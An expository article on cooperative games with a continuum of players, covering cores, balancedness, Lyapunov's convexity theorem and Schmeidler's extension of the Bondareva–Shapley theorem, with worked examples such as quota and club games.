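# Games with a continuum of players in characteristic-function form and their cores

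## The core and the idea of a continuum of players

A cooperative game is a mathematical description of what each group of people could secure for itself by acting together, leaving out how they bargain. The core is the set of outcomes that no group could improve on by breaking away. In a game with a continuum of players, the population is so large that no single member has any weight, roughly like a small buyer in a big market. The finite theory comes first because much of the continuum theory began as an attempt to extend it.

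### Finite games

Take players 1, …, n and write N for the whole set. A coalition is a group S of players from N. In a game with transferable utility, or "with side payments", each coalition has one number v(S), its worth: the total that its members can earn without outsiders and may split among themselves however they like. The empty coalition earns nothing, so v(∅) = 0. An outcome is a list of payoffs x₁, …, xₙ. Aumann and Shapley (1970), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV*, write the core as the set of payoff lists that satisfy

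Σ_{i∈S} xᵢ ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, and Σ_{i∈N} xᵢ = v(N).

The equation means that the players together earn enough to cover the payoffs. If the inequality fails for some S, its members together get less than they could earn on their own. They can leave, collect v(S), and divide it so that each member gets a little more.

Sometimes no payoff list passes. Suppose there are three players, any two of them can earn 1, all three together can also earn 1, and a player alone earns 0. Equal thirds will not hold, since players 1 and 2 can walk off and take 1/2 each. That split will not hold either: player 3, now with nothing, can offer player 1 a share of 3/4 and keep 1/4. To see that every division fails, write down what the pairs demand:

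x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Adding these gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3, so the players would need 3/2 between them, and they have 1. The core is empty. (If the trio could earn 3/2, the core would contain exactly one outcome, 1/2 each.)

To interpret that addition, suppose each pair works half-time. Every player belongs to two pairs, so every player's time is fully used, and the three pairs together produce 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2. This is more than the grand coalition produces, so however the grand coalition divides its output, some pair can do better by leaving.

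A family of coalitions is balanced if there are weights w_S ≥ 0 such that, for each player i, the weights of the coalitions containing i add up to 1. A partition of the players is the simplest case, with all weights equal to 1. Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, gives a less obvious example with four players: {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3,4}, with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. If each of those four coalitions can earn 1, the grand coalition must earn at least 5/3, or one of them could do better by leaving. A game with transferable utility is balanced if Σ w_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for every balanced family and its weights.

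The Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley found independently in the 1960s, is that a finite game with transferable utility has a nonempty core if and only if it is balanced. One direction takes a line. If x is in the core, then

Σ_S w_S v(S) ≤ Σ_S w_S Σ_{i∈S} xᵢ = Σ_i xᵢ Σ_{S∋i} w_S = Σ_i xᵢ = v(N).

The converse, that a balanced game has a nonempty core, follows from linear programming duality. The smallest total payoff that meets every coalition's demand equals the largest value of Σ w_S v(S) over all balancing weights. If the game is balanced, that value is at most v(N), so v(N) is enough to meet every demand. The test is also finite. As Shapley notes, it is enough to check the balanced families that contain no smaller balanced family, and each of these has at most n members and only one possible set of weights.

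### Games without side payments

Splitting a total requires something like money, which players can transfer and value alike. Often no such good exists. Two traders can swap wine for bread, for example, but they cannot transfer the pleasure of drinking the wine. In such games, each coalition S has a set V(S) of utility vectors instead of a single number. These vectors are the combinations of utility levels its members can secure. Transferable utility is the special case in which V(S) contains every vector whose entries for the members of S add up to at most v(S). In *On Kakutani's fixed point theorem, the K-K-M-S theorem and the core*, Shapley and Vohra (1991) define the core as the set of vectors feasible for N such that no coalition can secure more for every one of its members.

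A game without side payments is balanced if, for every balanced family of coalitions, any utility vector that each coalition in the family can secure for its members is feasible for the grand coalition N. Herbert Scarf proved in 1967 that every balanced game has a nonempty core.

Scarf's condition is sufficient for a nonempty core but not necessary, whereas the Bondareva–Shapley condition is both. Suppose there are three players, and each pair can secure utility 1 for both members, a single player can secure 0, and the trio can secure (2, 2, 0) or anything below it. Each pair can secure its part of (1, 1, 1) but the trio cannot secure the whole, so the game is not balanced. Yet (2, 2, 0) is in the core, because player 3 would gain by forming a pair but either partner would drop from 2 to 1. Linear programming duality, which proves the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, does not apply directly to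 Scarf's. Shapley and Vohra instead derive Scarf's theorem from Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which is also used in most proofs that competitive equilibria exist.

### Why a continuum

Economists call competition perfect when a market has so many participants that none of them can affect prices alone. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, observed that the usual models contradicted this assumption, because each of finitely many traders has some influence, however small. He proposed modelling the traders as the points of an interval, much as an idealised fluid is modelled as a continuum of particles. Totals then become integrals, and a single trader cannot affect them because changing an integrand at one point does not change the integral.

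The players are represented by the points of an interval rather than by an infinite list 1, 2, 3 and so on, because the players in a list cannot all have the same weight and a total weight of 1. If each has weight zero, the total is zero, and if each has the same positive weight, the total is infinite. In an interval of length 1, every point has length zero, so the players can all be equally small.

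Another approach is to keep the number of traders finite and study how the core changes as that number grows. Economists had tried this since the nineteenth century. But outcomes for ten traders and for a thousand are points in spaces of different dimension, so it is not clear what it means for one core to approach another. Gérard Debreu and Scarf avoided this problem in 1963 by fixing a finite number of types of trader and adding more copies of each type. Aumann thought this far from economic reality, and his model allows all traders to differ. His result is also sharper, because the core of his market coincides with the set of competitive allocations, which is not true for any finite number of traders.

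Aumann expected readers to find the idea of a continuum of players outlandish. He answered that a real fluid also has finitely many particles, yet nobody would do fluid mechanics by solving the equations of motion for each one. He also acknowledged that a company like General Motors is not a point in a continuum, and that a market containing one probably needs a mixed model, with a few large players and a continuum of small ones.

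### Measuring coalitions

Let the set of players be the unit interval, T = [0, 1]. Only some subsets of T count as coalitions, because length cannot be defined for all of them in a way that is additive over countable disjoint unions and unchanged when a set is shifted along the line. We therefore fix a σ-algebra Σ, a family of subsets that contains T, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any sequence of its members. The members of Σ are called measurable sets, and these are the coalitions. The excluded sets are so pathological that Aumann did not expect them to arise in an economic model.

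A measure μ assigns a nonnegative number to each measurable set, with μ(∅) = 0, and the measure of the union of any sequence of disjoint sets is the sum of their measures. The standard example on the unit interval is length (Lebesgue measure). Since μ(T) = 1, we can read μ(S) as the fraction of the population in S. With length as the measure, the coalition [0, 1/4] contains a quarter of the players.

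A null set is a set of measure zero. Any single player or finite group of players is null, and so is the infinite set of rational numbers in [0, 1]. Two sets that differ by a null set count as the same coalition, and "almost every player" means every player outside some null set. In Aumann's definition of the core, null coalitions cannot block anything because their resources are negligible.

The important property of the interval is that it has no atoms. An atom is a set of positive measure that cannot be split into two parts of positive measure, such as a single player with positive weight. A measure space without atoms is called atomless or nonatomic, and any such space would serve as well as the interval. Aumann mentions a region of the plane as an example.

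Payoffs must also be defined on coalitions, since a sum over uncountably many players makes no sense. Aumann and Shapley replace the payoff list with a function λ, where λ(S) is the total that coalition S receives. The core consists of those λ for which λ(T) = v(T) and λ(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S. They require only that λ be a charge, meaning that λ(A ∪ B) = λ(A) + λ(B) when A and B are disjoint. By induction, a charge is additive over any finite number of disjoint sets. A measure must also be additive over infinite sequences of disjoint sets.

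Charges can behave very differently from measures. For example, there is a charge on [0, 1] that assigns 1 to every measurable set containing an interval (0, ε) for some ε > 0, and 0 to every measurable set that misses such an interval. If we cut (0, 1] into the pieces (1/2, 1], (1/3, 1/2], (1/4, 1/3] and so on, every piece gets 0 but the whole gets 1. This is a bizarre way to share out money, because all of it goes to players near 0, yet any group that keeps some distance from 0 receives nothing. A measure cannot do this because it is countably additive, and much of the later theory is about when the core contains measures and not just charges.

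The three-player example also works in this setting. Let every coalition with more than half the population earn 1 and every other coalition earn 0. If T is divided into three groups A, B and C of measure 1/3 each, any two of them together earn 1. The same addition then gives λ(T) ≥ 3/2, so the core is again empty.

### Lyapunov's theorem

Games often involve several measures at once. One might give the number of people in a coalition, another its holdings of land, and another its holdings of grain. Together, m measures μ₁, …, μₘ assign each coalition S a point (μ₁(S), …, μₘ(S)) in m-dimensional space, and the set of all these points is the range. By Lyapunov's theorem of 1940, as Dai and Feinberg quote it in *Extension of Lyapunov's Convexity Theorem to Subranges* (2011), the range of a finite vector of finite measures is compact (closed and bounded), and it is convex if each measure is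 atomless. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

With atoms, the set of possible coalition weights may not be convex. For example, three equal players can form coalitions with 0, 1/3, 2/3 or all of the total weight, but none with half.

For example, let the players be the points of the unit interval, let μ₁ be length, and let player t own land at density 2t, so that μ₂(S) = ∫_S 2t dt and the total amount of land is 1. The empty coalition corresponds to (0, 0) and the full population to (1, 1). By convexity the midpoint (1/2, 1/2) is in the range, so some coalition contains exactly half the people and owns exactly half the land. One such coalition is [1/4, 3/4], which has length 1/2 and owns (3/4)² − (1/4)² = 9/16 − 1/16 = 1/2 of the land. A coalition with a fraction a of the people owns the least land when it is [0, a], which has a², and the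 most when it is [1 − a, 1], which has 2a − a². Every amount in between is possible, so the range is a lens-shaped region with corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Because the range is compact, it includes its boundary, so for each size some coalition attains the maximum amount of land rather than a sequence of coalitions only approaching it.

With two measures, one could find the halving coalition by sliding a window of length 1/2 along the interval until it held the right amount of land. With ten measures, a single window has too few degrees of freedom, but Lyapunov's theorem still guarantees that a halving coalition exists. The theorem also applies inside any coalition E, which therefore contains a part with exactly half of E's amount of each measure. According to *A bang-bang principle for the conditional expectation vector measure* (2022), a vector measure, even one with values in an infinite-dimensional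 space, has the Lyapunov property exactly when every measurable set has a part carrying half its measure.

In the three-player game, "each pair works half-time" was a figure of speech, since a pair cannot send half of player 1. In an atomless population, a coalition can literally work half-time by sending half of its people with half of its land and grain. If worth depends only on those quantities, this is equivalent to the whole coalition working at half strength.

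The number of measures has to be finite. For example, no set S can contain exactly half of every interval. Such a set would contain half of every measurable set, including itself, so it would have measure zero and could not contain half of any interval of positive length. Lyapunov showed in 1945 that both convexity and compactness can fail in infinitely many dimensions.

### Origins

Francis Edgeworth studied the core in 1881 as the "contract curve" of a market, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used it repeatedly in their 1944 book. Donald Gillies and Shapley named it in the early 1950s, and Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, extended it to games without side payments. Models with a continuum of players began at about the same time, with work by John Milnor and Shapley on measures of voting power. There were still only a handful of references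 on such models when Aumann's paper on markets appeared in 1964. Work on general worth functions followed. In a 1966 master's thesis at the Hebrew University, U. Liberman treated balanced games on a nonatomic player space, under a continuity condition on v. Schmeidler (1967), in *On Balanced Games with Infinitely Many Players*, then extended the Bondareva–Shapley theorem to an arbitrary set of players, and in 1969 Yakar Kannai published a study of countably additive measures in cores. Research on this continues, and Bartl and Pintér (2023), in *The κ-core and the κ-balancedness of TU games*, generalise these theorems to a scale of additivity conditions on payoffs. For games without side payments, theorems for a general measure space of players arrived only in the late 1970s. Shlomo Weber's *Some results on the weak core of a non-side-payment game* (1981) followed, with a nonemptiness theorem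 for a core in which blocking is harder.

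## How a characteristic function describes a game with a continuum of players

Suppose a club gives each member a benefit equal to the fraction of the population that belongs, roughly like a telephone network. If the members of S run their own club, each gets μ(S). When members can pay one another, only their total benefit matters, so the worth function v(S) = μ(S) · μ(S) = μ(S)² describes the game. When they cannot, we need the set V(S) of all utility functions u on S with u(t) ≤ μ(S) for almost every member t, instead of a single number.

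### Outcomes with transferable utility

With transferable utility, an outcome is again a charge λ with λ(T) = v(T), but λ must now be bounded. It is in the core if λ(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S. Cornet and Pintér (2026), in *On the Nonemptiness of the Core*, use this definition even when the coalitions form only a field, a family closed under complements and finite unions. Schmeidler defined the core in the same way but allowed only nonnegative worths. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (1999), in *The core of a class of non-atomic games*, require only that λ(T) ≤ v(T) for an outcome. This does not enlarge the core, because a core outcome must also satisfy λ(T) ≥ v(T).

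"Bounded" means that some constant C satisfies |λ(S)| ≤ C for every coalition S. This always holds with finitely many players, but Cornet and Pintér give an example with infinitely many players where requiring it makes the core empty. The players are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the coalitions are the finite sets and the sets that leave out only finitely many players. A coalition of k players is worth k, and a coalition that leaves out k players is worth −k, so v(T) = 0. Any charge λ in the core would have to equal v, because λ(S) ≥ v(S) and λ(T∖S) ≥ v(T∖S), while λ and v are both additive and total 0 on T. But v is unbounded, so no such λ exists.

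If v never falls below some number L, this cannot happen, because a charge that meets the core conditions satisfies λ(S) = v(T) − λ(T∖S) ≤ v(T) − L. All its values therefore lie between L and v(T) − L.

### From coalitions to players

In a finite game, a payoff list and a charge carry the same information. As Bartl and Pintér note in a 2022 paper on Schmeidler's theorem, adding up the entries of the list gives the charge, and the values λ({i}) give the list back. On a nonatomic player space, the values λ({t}) usually don't determine the charge. In the club with side payments, for example, let λ = μ. The total payment is 1, but each player gets λ({t}) = 0. The same is true of the measure with λ([0, a]) = a², although it gives coalitions near 1 much more than coalitions of the same size near 0. We therefore need the payments to coalitions to distinguish the two outcomes.

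To describe λ player by player, we need a payoff density, a function g with λ(S) = ∫_S g dμ. Komiya (2001), in *Related Topics to Transferable Utility Games*, calls it an outcome density. When T = [0, 1] and μ is length, λ = μ has density 1, and the measure with λ([0, a]) = a² has density 2t. The value g(t) is a rate per unit of population, not an amount of money that player t receives. Since μ(T) = 1, the average of g is v(T). The density is unique only up to a null set, so changing g at one player does not change λ.

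Equal payment and payment with density 2t are both in the core of the club game. Equal payment gives each coalition S the amount μ(S), which is at least its worth, μ(S)². With density 2t, the worst-paid coalition of size a is [0, a], and it gets a², which equals its worth. Density 3t² is too unequal to be in the core, because the coalition [0, 1/2] gets 1/8 but could earn 1/4.

By the Radon–Nikodym theorem, λ has an integrable density exactly when it is countably additive and assigns zero to every null set. If λ assigns the whole total to player 1/2, it has no density, because the integral of any density over a single point is zero. The charge from the first section that assigns everything to players near 0 has no density either, because it is not countably additive.

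If an outcome has no density, we can still test the core inequalities one coalition at a time, but we cannot say anything about individual players, such as how much a typical member of S gets or whether almost every member would gain by leaving. Such an outcome therefore has no counterpart in a game without side payments, where outcomes are functions on the player space.

### Utility functions in place of a total

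Without side payments, V assigns to each coalition S of positive measure a set V(S) of measurable functions u on S, where u(t) is the utility of member t. An outcome is a function in V(T). It can be defined directly on players, without first defining payoffs to coalitions, because utilities are not added across players.

| | Transferable utility | No side payments |
|---|---|---|
| What S can secure | a number v(S) | a set V(S) of measurable functions on S |
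| Outcome | a bounded charge λ with λ(T) = v(T) | a function u in V(T) |
| S can improve on it if | λ(S) < v(S) | some w in V(S) has w > u almost everywhere on S |

For finite games, *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* (2026) defines V(S) using utilities for the members of S only, while Aumann's 1961 paper uses vectors with an entry for every player and lets the entries for players outside S be anything. Both notations contain the same information. With a continuum of players, one can likewise use functions on S or functions on T.

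The choice of function space matters more. The widest choice is all measurable functions on S. A narrower one is L₁(S), the functions with a finite integral. Komiya's traders have utility functions of this kind, and so do the players in Askoura's *On the core of normal form games with a continuum of players* (2019), which assumes that a single integrable function bounds the payoffs in absolute value. L∞(S), the functions that are bounded outside some null set, is narrower still. It excludes payoffs such as 1/(2√t), which integrates to 1 on [0, 1] but is unbounded near 0. The chosen space also comes with a notion of convergence, which matters when we require V(S) to be closed.

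### The usual requirements

*Superadditivity.* Aumann and Shapley explain this as the condition that disjoint coalitions do not lose by joining forces. In symbols,

v(A ∪ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) whenever A and B are disjoint.

For V, superadditivity means that a function on A ∪ B belongs to V(A ∪ B) if its restriction to A is in V(A) and its restriction to B is in V(B). Superadditivity rules out crowding, as in the game v(S) = √μ(S), where two halves of the population earn about 0.71 each apart but only 1 together. No division of 1 can satisfy both halves, so the core is empty. Einy and colleagues observe that any game with a nonempty core must satisfy v(A) + v(B) ≤ v(A ∪ B) at least when A ∪ B = T. But superadditivity does not guarantee a nonempty core. The majority game of the first section is superadditive, since two disjoint coalitions cannot both have a majority, and its core is empty.

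*Comprehensiveness* requires that if u is in V(S) and w ≤ u almost everywhere on S, then w is also in V(S). Members can always throw utility away, so a coalition that can secure 2 for each member can also secure 1. The condition comes from taking "secure u" to mean "get at least u", as in Aumann's version. He kept a separate set H of payoff vectors that all the players together can actually produce, and in what he called an ordinary game, V(N) contains every vector at or below some member of H.

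As a side effect, the core can contain waste. In the club without side payments, suppose half the population has utility 1 and the other half has 0.6, although everyone could have 1. No coalition can make all its members better off, because the first half already has the most that any club provides and the second half could secure only 0.5 by leaving. Konishi and Simeonov (2025), in *Nonemptiness of the f‐Core Without Comprehensiveness*, do without the comprehensiveness condition in a model with finite coalitions.

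*Closedness* means that if functions in V(S) converge to u, then u is in V(S). Without this condition, the core can be empty merely because the best outcome is missing. For example, if V(T) contained exactly the functions that are below 1 almost everywhere, T could improve on every outcome u in V(T) by moving to (u + 1)/2. Worth functions have a similar problem at T. Komiya defines the worth of a coalition of traders as a supremum, while Aumann and Shapley use a maximum and note that its existence is not trivial. A supremum is harmless for smaller coalitions, because a coalition that gets less than v(S) can still secure more than it gets, but the grand coalition may be unable to produce v(T) itself.

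*Boundedness.* What T can secure must also be bounded above. If V(T) contained the constant functions 1, 2, 3 and so on, with everything below them, T could always do better and the core would again be empty. For finite games, Askoura requires an upper bound on V(N). For v, the total is already limited because v(T) must be a real number. The lower bound L discussed above is a separate condition.

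Einy and colleagues call a coalition A null in the game v if v(S ∪ A) = v(S) for every S disjoint from A. Indifference to null sets requires every set of measure zero to be null in v. For V, it requires V(A) and V(B) to contain the same functions, up to sets of measure zero, when A and B differ by a set of measure zero.

Requiring v to ignore null sets rules out players who have power but measure zero. For example, suppose v(S) = 1 if player 1/2 belongs to S, and 0 otherwise. The only core outcome gives everything to that player, so it has no density. If v is nonnegative and ignores null sets, every core outcome gives null sets nothing. Schmeidler showed that for a null set A, a core charge λ satisfies 0 ≤ λ(A) = v(T) − λ(T∖A) ≤ v(T) − v(T∖A) = 0. Countable additivity of λ needs a separate continuity condition on v.

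Aumann also required each V(S) to be convex, whereas *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* assumes only that each V(S) is nonempty, closed and comprehensive.

### A worth function as a special case

Any worth function that ignores null sets can be rewritten as a utility characteristic function:

V(S) = { u in L₁(S) : ∫_S u dμ ≤ v(S) }.

An integral replaces the sum of the finite case. To see that this keeps the meaning of the core, take an outcome u and a coalition S of positive measure. If some w in V(S) is greater than u almost everywhere on S, then ∫_S u dμ < ∫_S w dμ ≤ v(S), so S gets less than its worth. Conversely, if S falls short of its worth by d > 0, then

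w = u + d/μ(S)

is in V(S) and makes every member better off. So u is in the core of V exactly when ∫_S u dμ ≥ v(S) for every S. Taking S = T gives ∫_T u dμ = v(T), so u is the density of an outcome in the core of v.

In the club with density 3t², the coalition [0, 1/2] falls short by 1/8 and has measure 1/2, so every member can gain 1/4. When utility is transferable, any coalition that can improve can give all its members the same positive gain. Without side payments, this may be impossible because some members' gains may have to be arbitrarily small.

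Translating v into V can lose outcomes. For example, let v(S) = 1 if S contains almost all of some interval (0, ε), and 0 otherwise. The core of v contains a charge that assigns 1 to every interval (0, ε) and 0 to every null set. But a density u in the core of V would need ∫₀^ε u dt ≥ 1 for every ε > 0. This is impossible because the integral tends to 0 as ε does, so the core of V is empty.

These sets V(S) are convex and comprehensive, and they are superadditive exactly when v is. They are closed in L₁, but not under almost-everywhere convergence. For example, suppose v(T) = 0 and let uₙ equal −n on [0, 1/n) and 1 elsewhere. The integral of uₙ is −1/n, so uₙ belongs to V(T). The functions uₙ converge to 1 at every point except 0, but the constant function 1 has integral 1, which exceeds v(T), so it is not in V(T).

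In a finite game where no payoff can be below 0, no player can get more than the total. This bound fails with a continuum of players, because giving n to each member of a coalition of measure 1/n uses only 1 unit of the total, however large n is. Compactness arguments from the finite theory therefore do not apply directly.

### Which coalitions can block

Askoura, like Aumann, lets only coalitions of positive measure block. Without this restriction, a null coalition with any feasible function could block every outcome, because the condition for improvement, "w > u almost everywhere on S", is always true when S is null. Utility functions are also defined only up to null sets, so a single player's payoff has no definite value on which to base an objection.

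The core still protects almost every player, although no single player can block an outcome. Suppose every coalition of positive measure can secure 0 for each of its members. If an outcome gave every member of such a coalition less than 0, the coalition would block it. Almost every player therefore gets at least 0 in any core outcome.

Small groups do count in a rival model. Kaneko and Wooders (1986), in *The core of a game with a continuum of players*, permit only finite coalitions, and an outcome comes from a partition of the whole population into such coalitions. Finite coalitions describe marriages or small firms better than a coalition containing a tenth of the population does.

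### What the form leaves out

A characteristic function specifies what each coalition can get, but not how. For example, v(S) = μ(S) could describe a game in which each player makes a product worth 1, or one in which each already owns such a product. The core is the same in both cases. Even when v(S) is defined as the most utility S can get in a market by redistributing its goods, v alone does not show who trades what or at what price.

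The characteristic function V also leaves out the players' strategies. Aumann's 1961 paper shows how to calculate V from a game's strategies and payoffs, but this first requires a definition of when a coalition is "effective" for a payoff. The definition can require the coalition to have a plan that secures the payoff whatever the outsiders do, or only that the outsiders cannot prevent the payoff. Aumann showed that these definitions differ, so the rules of the game do not determine V by themselves.

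The difficulty is greatest when outsiders affect the coalition. If S is a group of fishing crews, its catch depends on how many other boats go out, but v(S) is a single number. Assuming that outsiders harm S as much as they can gives S the lowest worth it might have, which makes S less able to object and can enlarge the core. This assumption can also make the worth negative, for example when outsiders can dump waste on the members. Bartl and Pintér give economies with such external effects as one reason to study games whose worths may be negative, which Schmeidler's original theorem did not cover.

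## When a game with transferable utility has a nonempty core

A finite game has a nonempty core exactly when it is balanced. In 1967 Schmeidler proved that the same is true for any set of players, as long as no coalition has a negative worth. There may be infinitely many families of coalitions to check, but each family contains only finitely many coalitions.

### The balancedness test

Write χ_A for the indicator function of a coalition A, which equals 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. Let the coalitions form a field, and let v be bounded and nonnegative with v(T) > 0. Schmeidler calls the game balanced if

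a₁v(A₁) + … + aₖv(Aₖ) ≤ v(T)

for all finite lists of coalitions A₁, …, Aₖ and weights aᵢ ≥ 0 with a₁χ_{A₁} + … + aₖχ_{Aₖ} ≤ χ_T. His theorem is that the core contains a charge if and only if the game is balanced.

The condition on the weights means that nobody works more than full time. In the finite theory, players had to work exactly full time, but this makes no difference when worths are nonnegative, because players with time to spare can form further coalitions that earn at least 0.

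One direction is easy and uses the same algebra as the finite case, except that the weights may now leave some time unused. The argument therefore needs nonnegative worths, which ensure that any λ in the core satisfies λ(S) ≥ v(S) ≥ 0 for every S, so unused time cannot have a negative value.

The theorem assumes neither a measure on the players nor continuity of v. It also implies that whenever the core is empty, this can be proved with a finite list of coalitions whose worths, suitably weighted, sum to more than v(T).

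### The quota game

Suppose a coalition S can earn v(S) = 1 if its share of the population, μ(S), is at least q, and v(S) = 0 otherwise, where μ is atomless and 0 < q ≤ 1.

When q = 0.9, the core is empty even though a coalition needs nearly everybody to earn 1. If we cut T into ten slices of measure 1/10, the ten coalitions that each omit one slice have measure 0.9 and earn 1 each. Every player belongs to nine of them, so if each coalition has weight 1/9, the weights sum to 1 for every player. The weighted total of the coalitions' worths is then 10/9, which exceeds v(T) = 1 and so rules out a core allocation. More directly, a core allocation would have to give each of the ten coalitions at least 1, leaving nothing for the slice it omits. All ten slices would then get nothing, although together they must receive 1.

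The same construction works for every q below 1. Choose a whole number n ≥ 2 with 1/n ≤ 1 − q and divide T into n slices of equal measure. A coalition that omits one slice has measure 1 − 1/n ≥ q, so it earns 1. Every player belongs to n − 1 of these coalitions, so giving each coalition weight 1/(n − 1) yields a weighted total of n/(n − 1) > 1. For q = 0.99, this takes 100 slices, and the total is only 100/99.

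To make the core nonempty, the grand coalition would have to earn at least 1/q. Earning 1/q is enough, because the outcome μ/q gives at least 1 to every coalition of measure q or more. Earning less is not enough. If q = k/m for whole numbers k and m, we can arrange m equal slices in a circle and give weight 1/k to each of the m coalitions of k consecutive slices, for a total of m/k = 1/q. If q is irrational, fractions slightly above q give totals as close to 1/q as we like.

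At q = 1 the core is very large. It consists of all nonnegative charges that have total 1 and give null sets nothing, including every charge with a density g ≥ 0 whose integral is 1. In a finite population of equal players with q < 1, the core becomes empty once there are enough players. With nine players and q = 0.9, eight make up only 8/9 of the population, so all nine are needed and the core contains every division of 1 into nonnegative shares. With ten players, any nine are enough, so the core is empty. In an atomless population with q < 1, the others can always do without a sufficiently small group, so the core is empty.

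In a game where every worth is 0 or 1 and v(T) = 1, a coalition is called winning if it earns 1. The core of such a game is nonempty exactly when every finite list of winning coalitions has a common member. If every such list has a common member, the weights on winning coalitions cannot add up to more than 1, because the weights on the coalitions containing any one player add up to at most 1. If some list has no common member, every player is outside at least one coalition on it. A core payoff would have to give each winning coalition the whole 1 and the players outside it nothing, so all the players together would get nothing instead of 1.

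Bartl and Pintér give a game that looks like a quota game but passes this test. The players are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a coalition wins if it omits at most one of them. No player is indispensable, but any finite number of winning coalitions together omit only finitely many players, so they have members in common and the core is nonempty. Every outcome in the core gives each single player 0, since the others can win without that player.

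### Why balancedness is enough

To prove the harder direction, Schmeidler starts with the simple functions, which are the finite combinations of indicator functions of coalitions. We can think of a nonnegative simple function x as a time budget, where x(t) is the time that player t has available. Define

p(x) = sup { Σ aᵢv(Aᵢ) : aᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ aᵢχ_{Aᵢ} ≤ x },

where the supremum is over finite lists. This is the most that the players can earn by working part-time in various coalitions within the budget.

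If all players have twice as much time, they can earn twice as much, and in general p(ax) = a·p(x) for a ≥ 0. Also,

p(x + y) ≥ p(x) + p(y),

because the players can carry out a schedule that fits x and a schedule that fits y, and together these fit x + y. So p is superadditive. Balancedness means that p(χ_T) = v(T). It also keeps p finite, since a budget that never exceeds c cannot earn more than c·v(T).

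The aim is to find a linear function F on the simple functions with F(χ_T) = v(T) and F(x) ≥ p(x) for every nonnegative x. Then λ(A) = F(χ_A) defines a charge in the core. The function λ is additive because χ_{A∪B} = χ_A + χ_B for disjoint A and B, and it satisfies λ(A) ≥ p(χ_A) ≥ v(A). It is bounded because p is nonnegative, and therefore so is λ.

We begin with only the multiples of χ_T, where F(cχ_T) = c·v(T), and then add one coalition at a time. Suppose that we have already defined F on a linear space Y of simple functions, that Y contains χ_T, and that F ≥ p for the nonnegative functions in Y. Let A be a coalition whose indicator function is not in Y. We have to choose a payment c for A and set F(y + aχ_A) = F(y) + ac. Because p(ax) = a·p(x), it is enough to check a = 1 and a = −1. These give two requirements:

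c ≥ p(y + χ_A) − F(y) for all y in Y with y + χ_A ≥ 0,

c ≤ F(z) − p(z − χ_A) for all z in Y with z − χ_A ≥ 0.

A suitable c exists if no lower bound exceeds an upper bound. This follows from superadditivity, because

p(y + χ_A) + p(z − χ_A) ≤ p(y + z) ≤ F(y + z) = F(y) + F(z).

For example, take the club game of the previous section, where v(S) = μ(S)², and let the first new coalition be [0, 1/2]. It can earn 1/4 alone. The other half of the population can too, which leaves at most 3/4 for [0, 1/2], and any payment from 1/4 to 3/4 is allowed. If we choose 1/4, the next coalition, say [0, 1/4], must get at least 1/16, and at most 3/16 because [1/4, 1/2] also needs 1/16. Earlier choices narrow the range for later ones, but at least one allowed payment always remains.

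If there were only countably many coalitions, we could list them and extend F to one at a time. For larger families, the proof applies Zorn's lemma to the extensions of F that satisfy F ≥ p. Any chain of these extensions has a common extension on the union of their domains, so some extension cannot be extended further. It must be defined on all simple functions, since otherwise we could add another coalition. The argument closely follows the proof of the Hahn–Banach theorem, which extends linear functions from a subspace to the whole space. Like that theorem, it shows that an outcome exists without giving a formula for it.

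### Negative worths

Suppose the players in [0, 1/2] each bring in revenue at rate 1 and the others each cause costs at rate 1, so that

v(S) = μ(S ∩ [0, 1/2]) − μ(S ∩ (1/2, 1]).

Since v is a bounded charge, it is the only outcome in its core. But the game fails the test above, because the coalition [0, 1/2] earns 1/2 while v(T) = 0. The condition on the weights is an inequality, so we can leave out players who lower the total, whereas a core outcome has to divide v(T), which includes their negative contributions.

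With negative worths, the right test therefore requires Σ aᵢχ_{Aᵢ} = χ_T, as in the finite theory. Bartl and Pintér showed in their 2022 paper on Schmeidler's theorem that if v is bounded below, its core is nonempty exactly when v is balanced in this sense. The test with an inequality instead determines whether the core contains a nonnegative outcome. Cornet (2025) proved this in *Characterizing arbitrage-free Choquet pricing rules* for games of bounded variation on a σ-algebra. Bounded variation means that a single bound applies to the sum of the absolute changes in v along every increasing chain of coalitions. One half of Cornet's result is already implicit in Schmeidler's construction. If a game passes the test with an inequality, the construction gives a nonnegative outcome whatever the signs of the worths, because players can always stay idle and so p is never negative.

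Much of the equivalence for games bounded below was already known. Marinacci and Montrucchio (2003), in *Introduction to the Mathematics of Ambiguity*, proved it for bounded games whose worths can be positive or negative. Their theorem covers every balanced game that is bounded below, because such a game is also bounded above: balancedness implies v(A) + v(T∖A) ≤ v(T), so if no worth is below L, none exceeds v(T) − L. The newer paper adds an example showing that the lower bound is necessary, and results for restricted families of coalitions.

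Bartl and Pintér's proof uses compactness. Any finite collection of coalitions cuts T into finitely many pieces, and each coalition in the collection is a union of pieces. The finite game whose players are these pieces is balanced because v is, so by the Bondareva–Shapley theorem we can divide v(T) among the pieces in a way that satisfies every union of them. Giving each piece's payoff to a single player in it defines a charge on all coalitions that satisfies those in the collection. The total variation of this charge, which is the sum of the absolute values of its payments, is at most v(T) − 2L. The charges within this bound form a compact set if convergence means convergence of the payment to each coalition. In a compact set, if every finite subset of a family of closed conditions can be met together, so can the whole family. So some charge satisfies every coalition at once.

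Bartl and Pintér write that Schmeidler's proof cannot give their generalisation. That is true of p as Schmeidler defined it, but the proof works if we require Σ aᵢχ_{Aᵢ} = x in the definition. Then p is still superadditive and finite, and the extension step still produces a charge λ with λ(T) = v(T) and λ(S) ≥ v(S) for every S, whatever the signs of the worths. The only remaining problem is that λ may be unbounded, which a lower bound on v rules out, as the previous section showed. *Algebraic duality theorems for infinite LP problems* (Pintér, 2011) also proves duality theorems for infinite linear programs on vector spaces without a topology, and applies them to games with arbitrarily many players.

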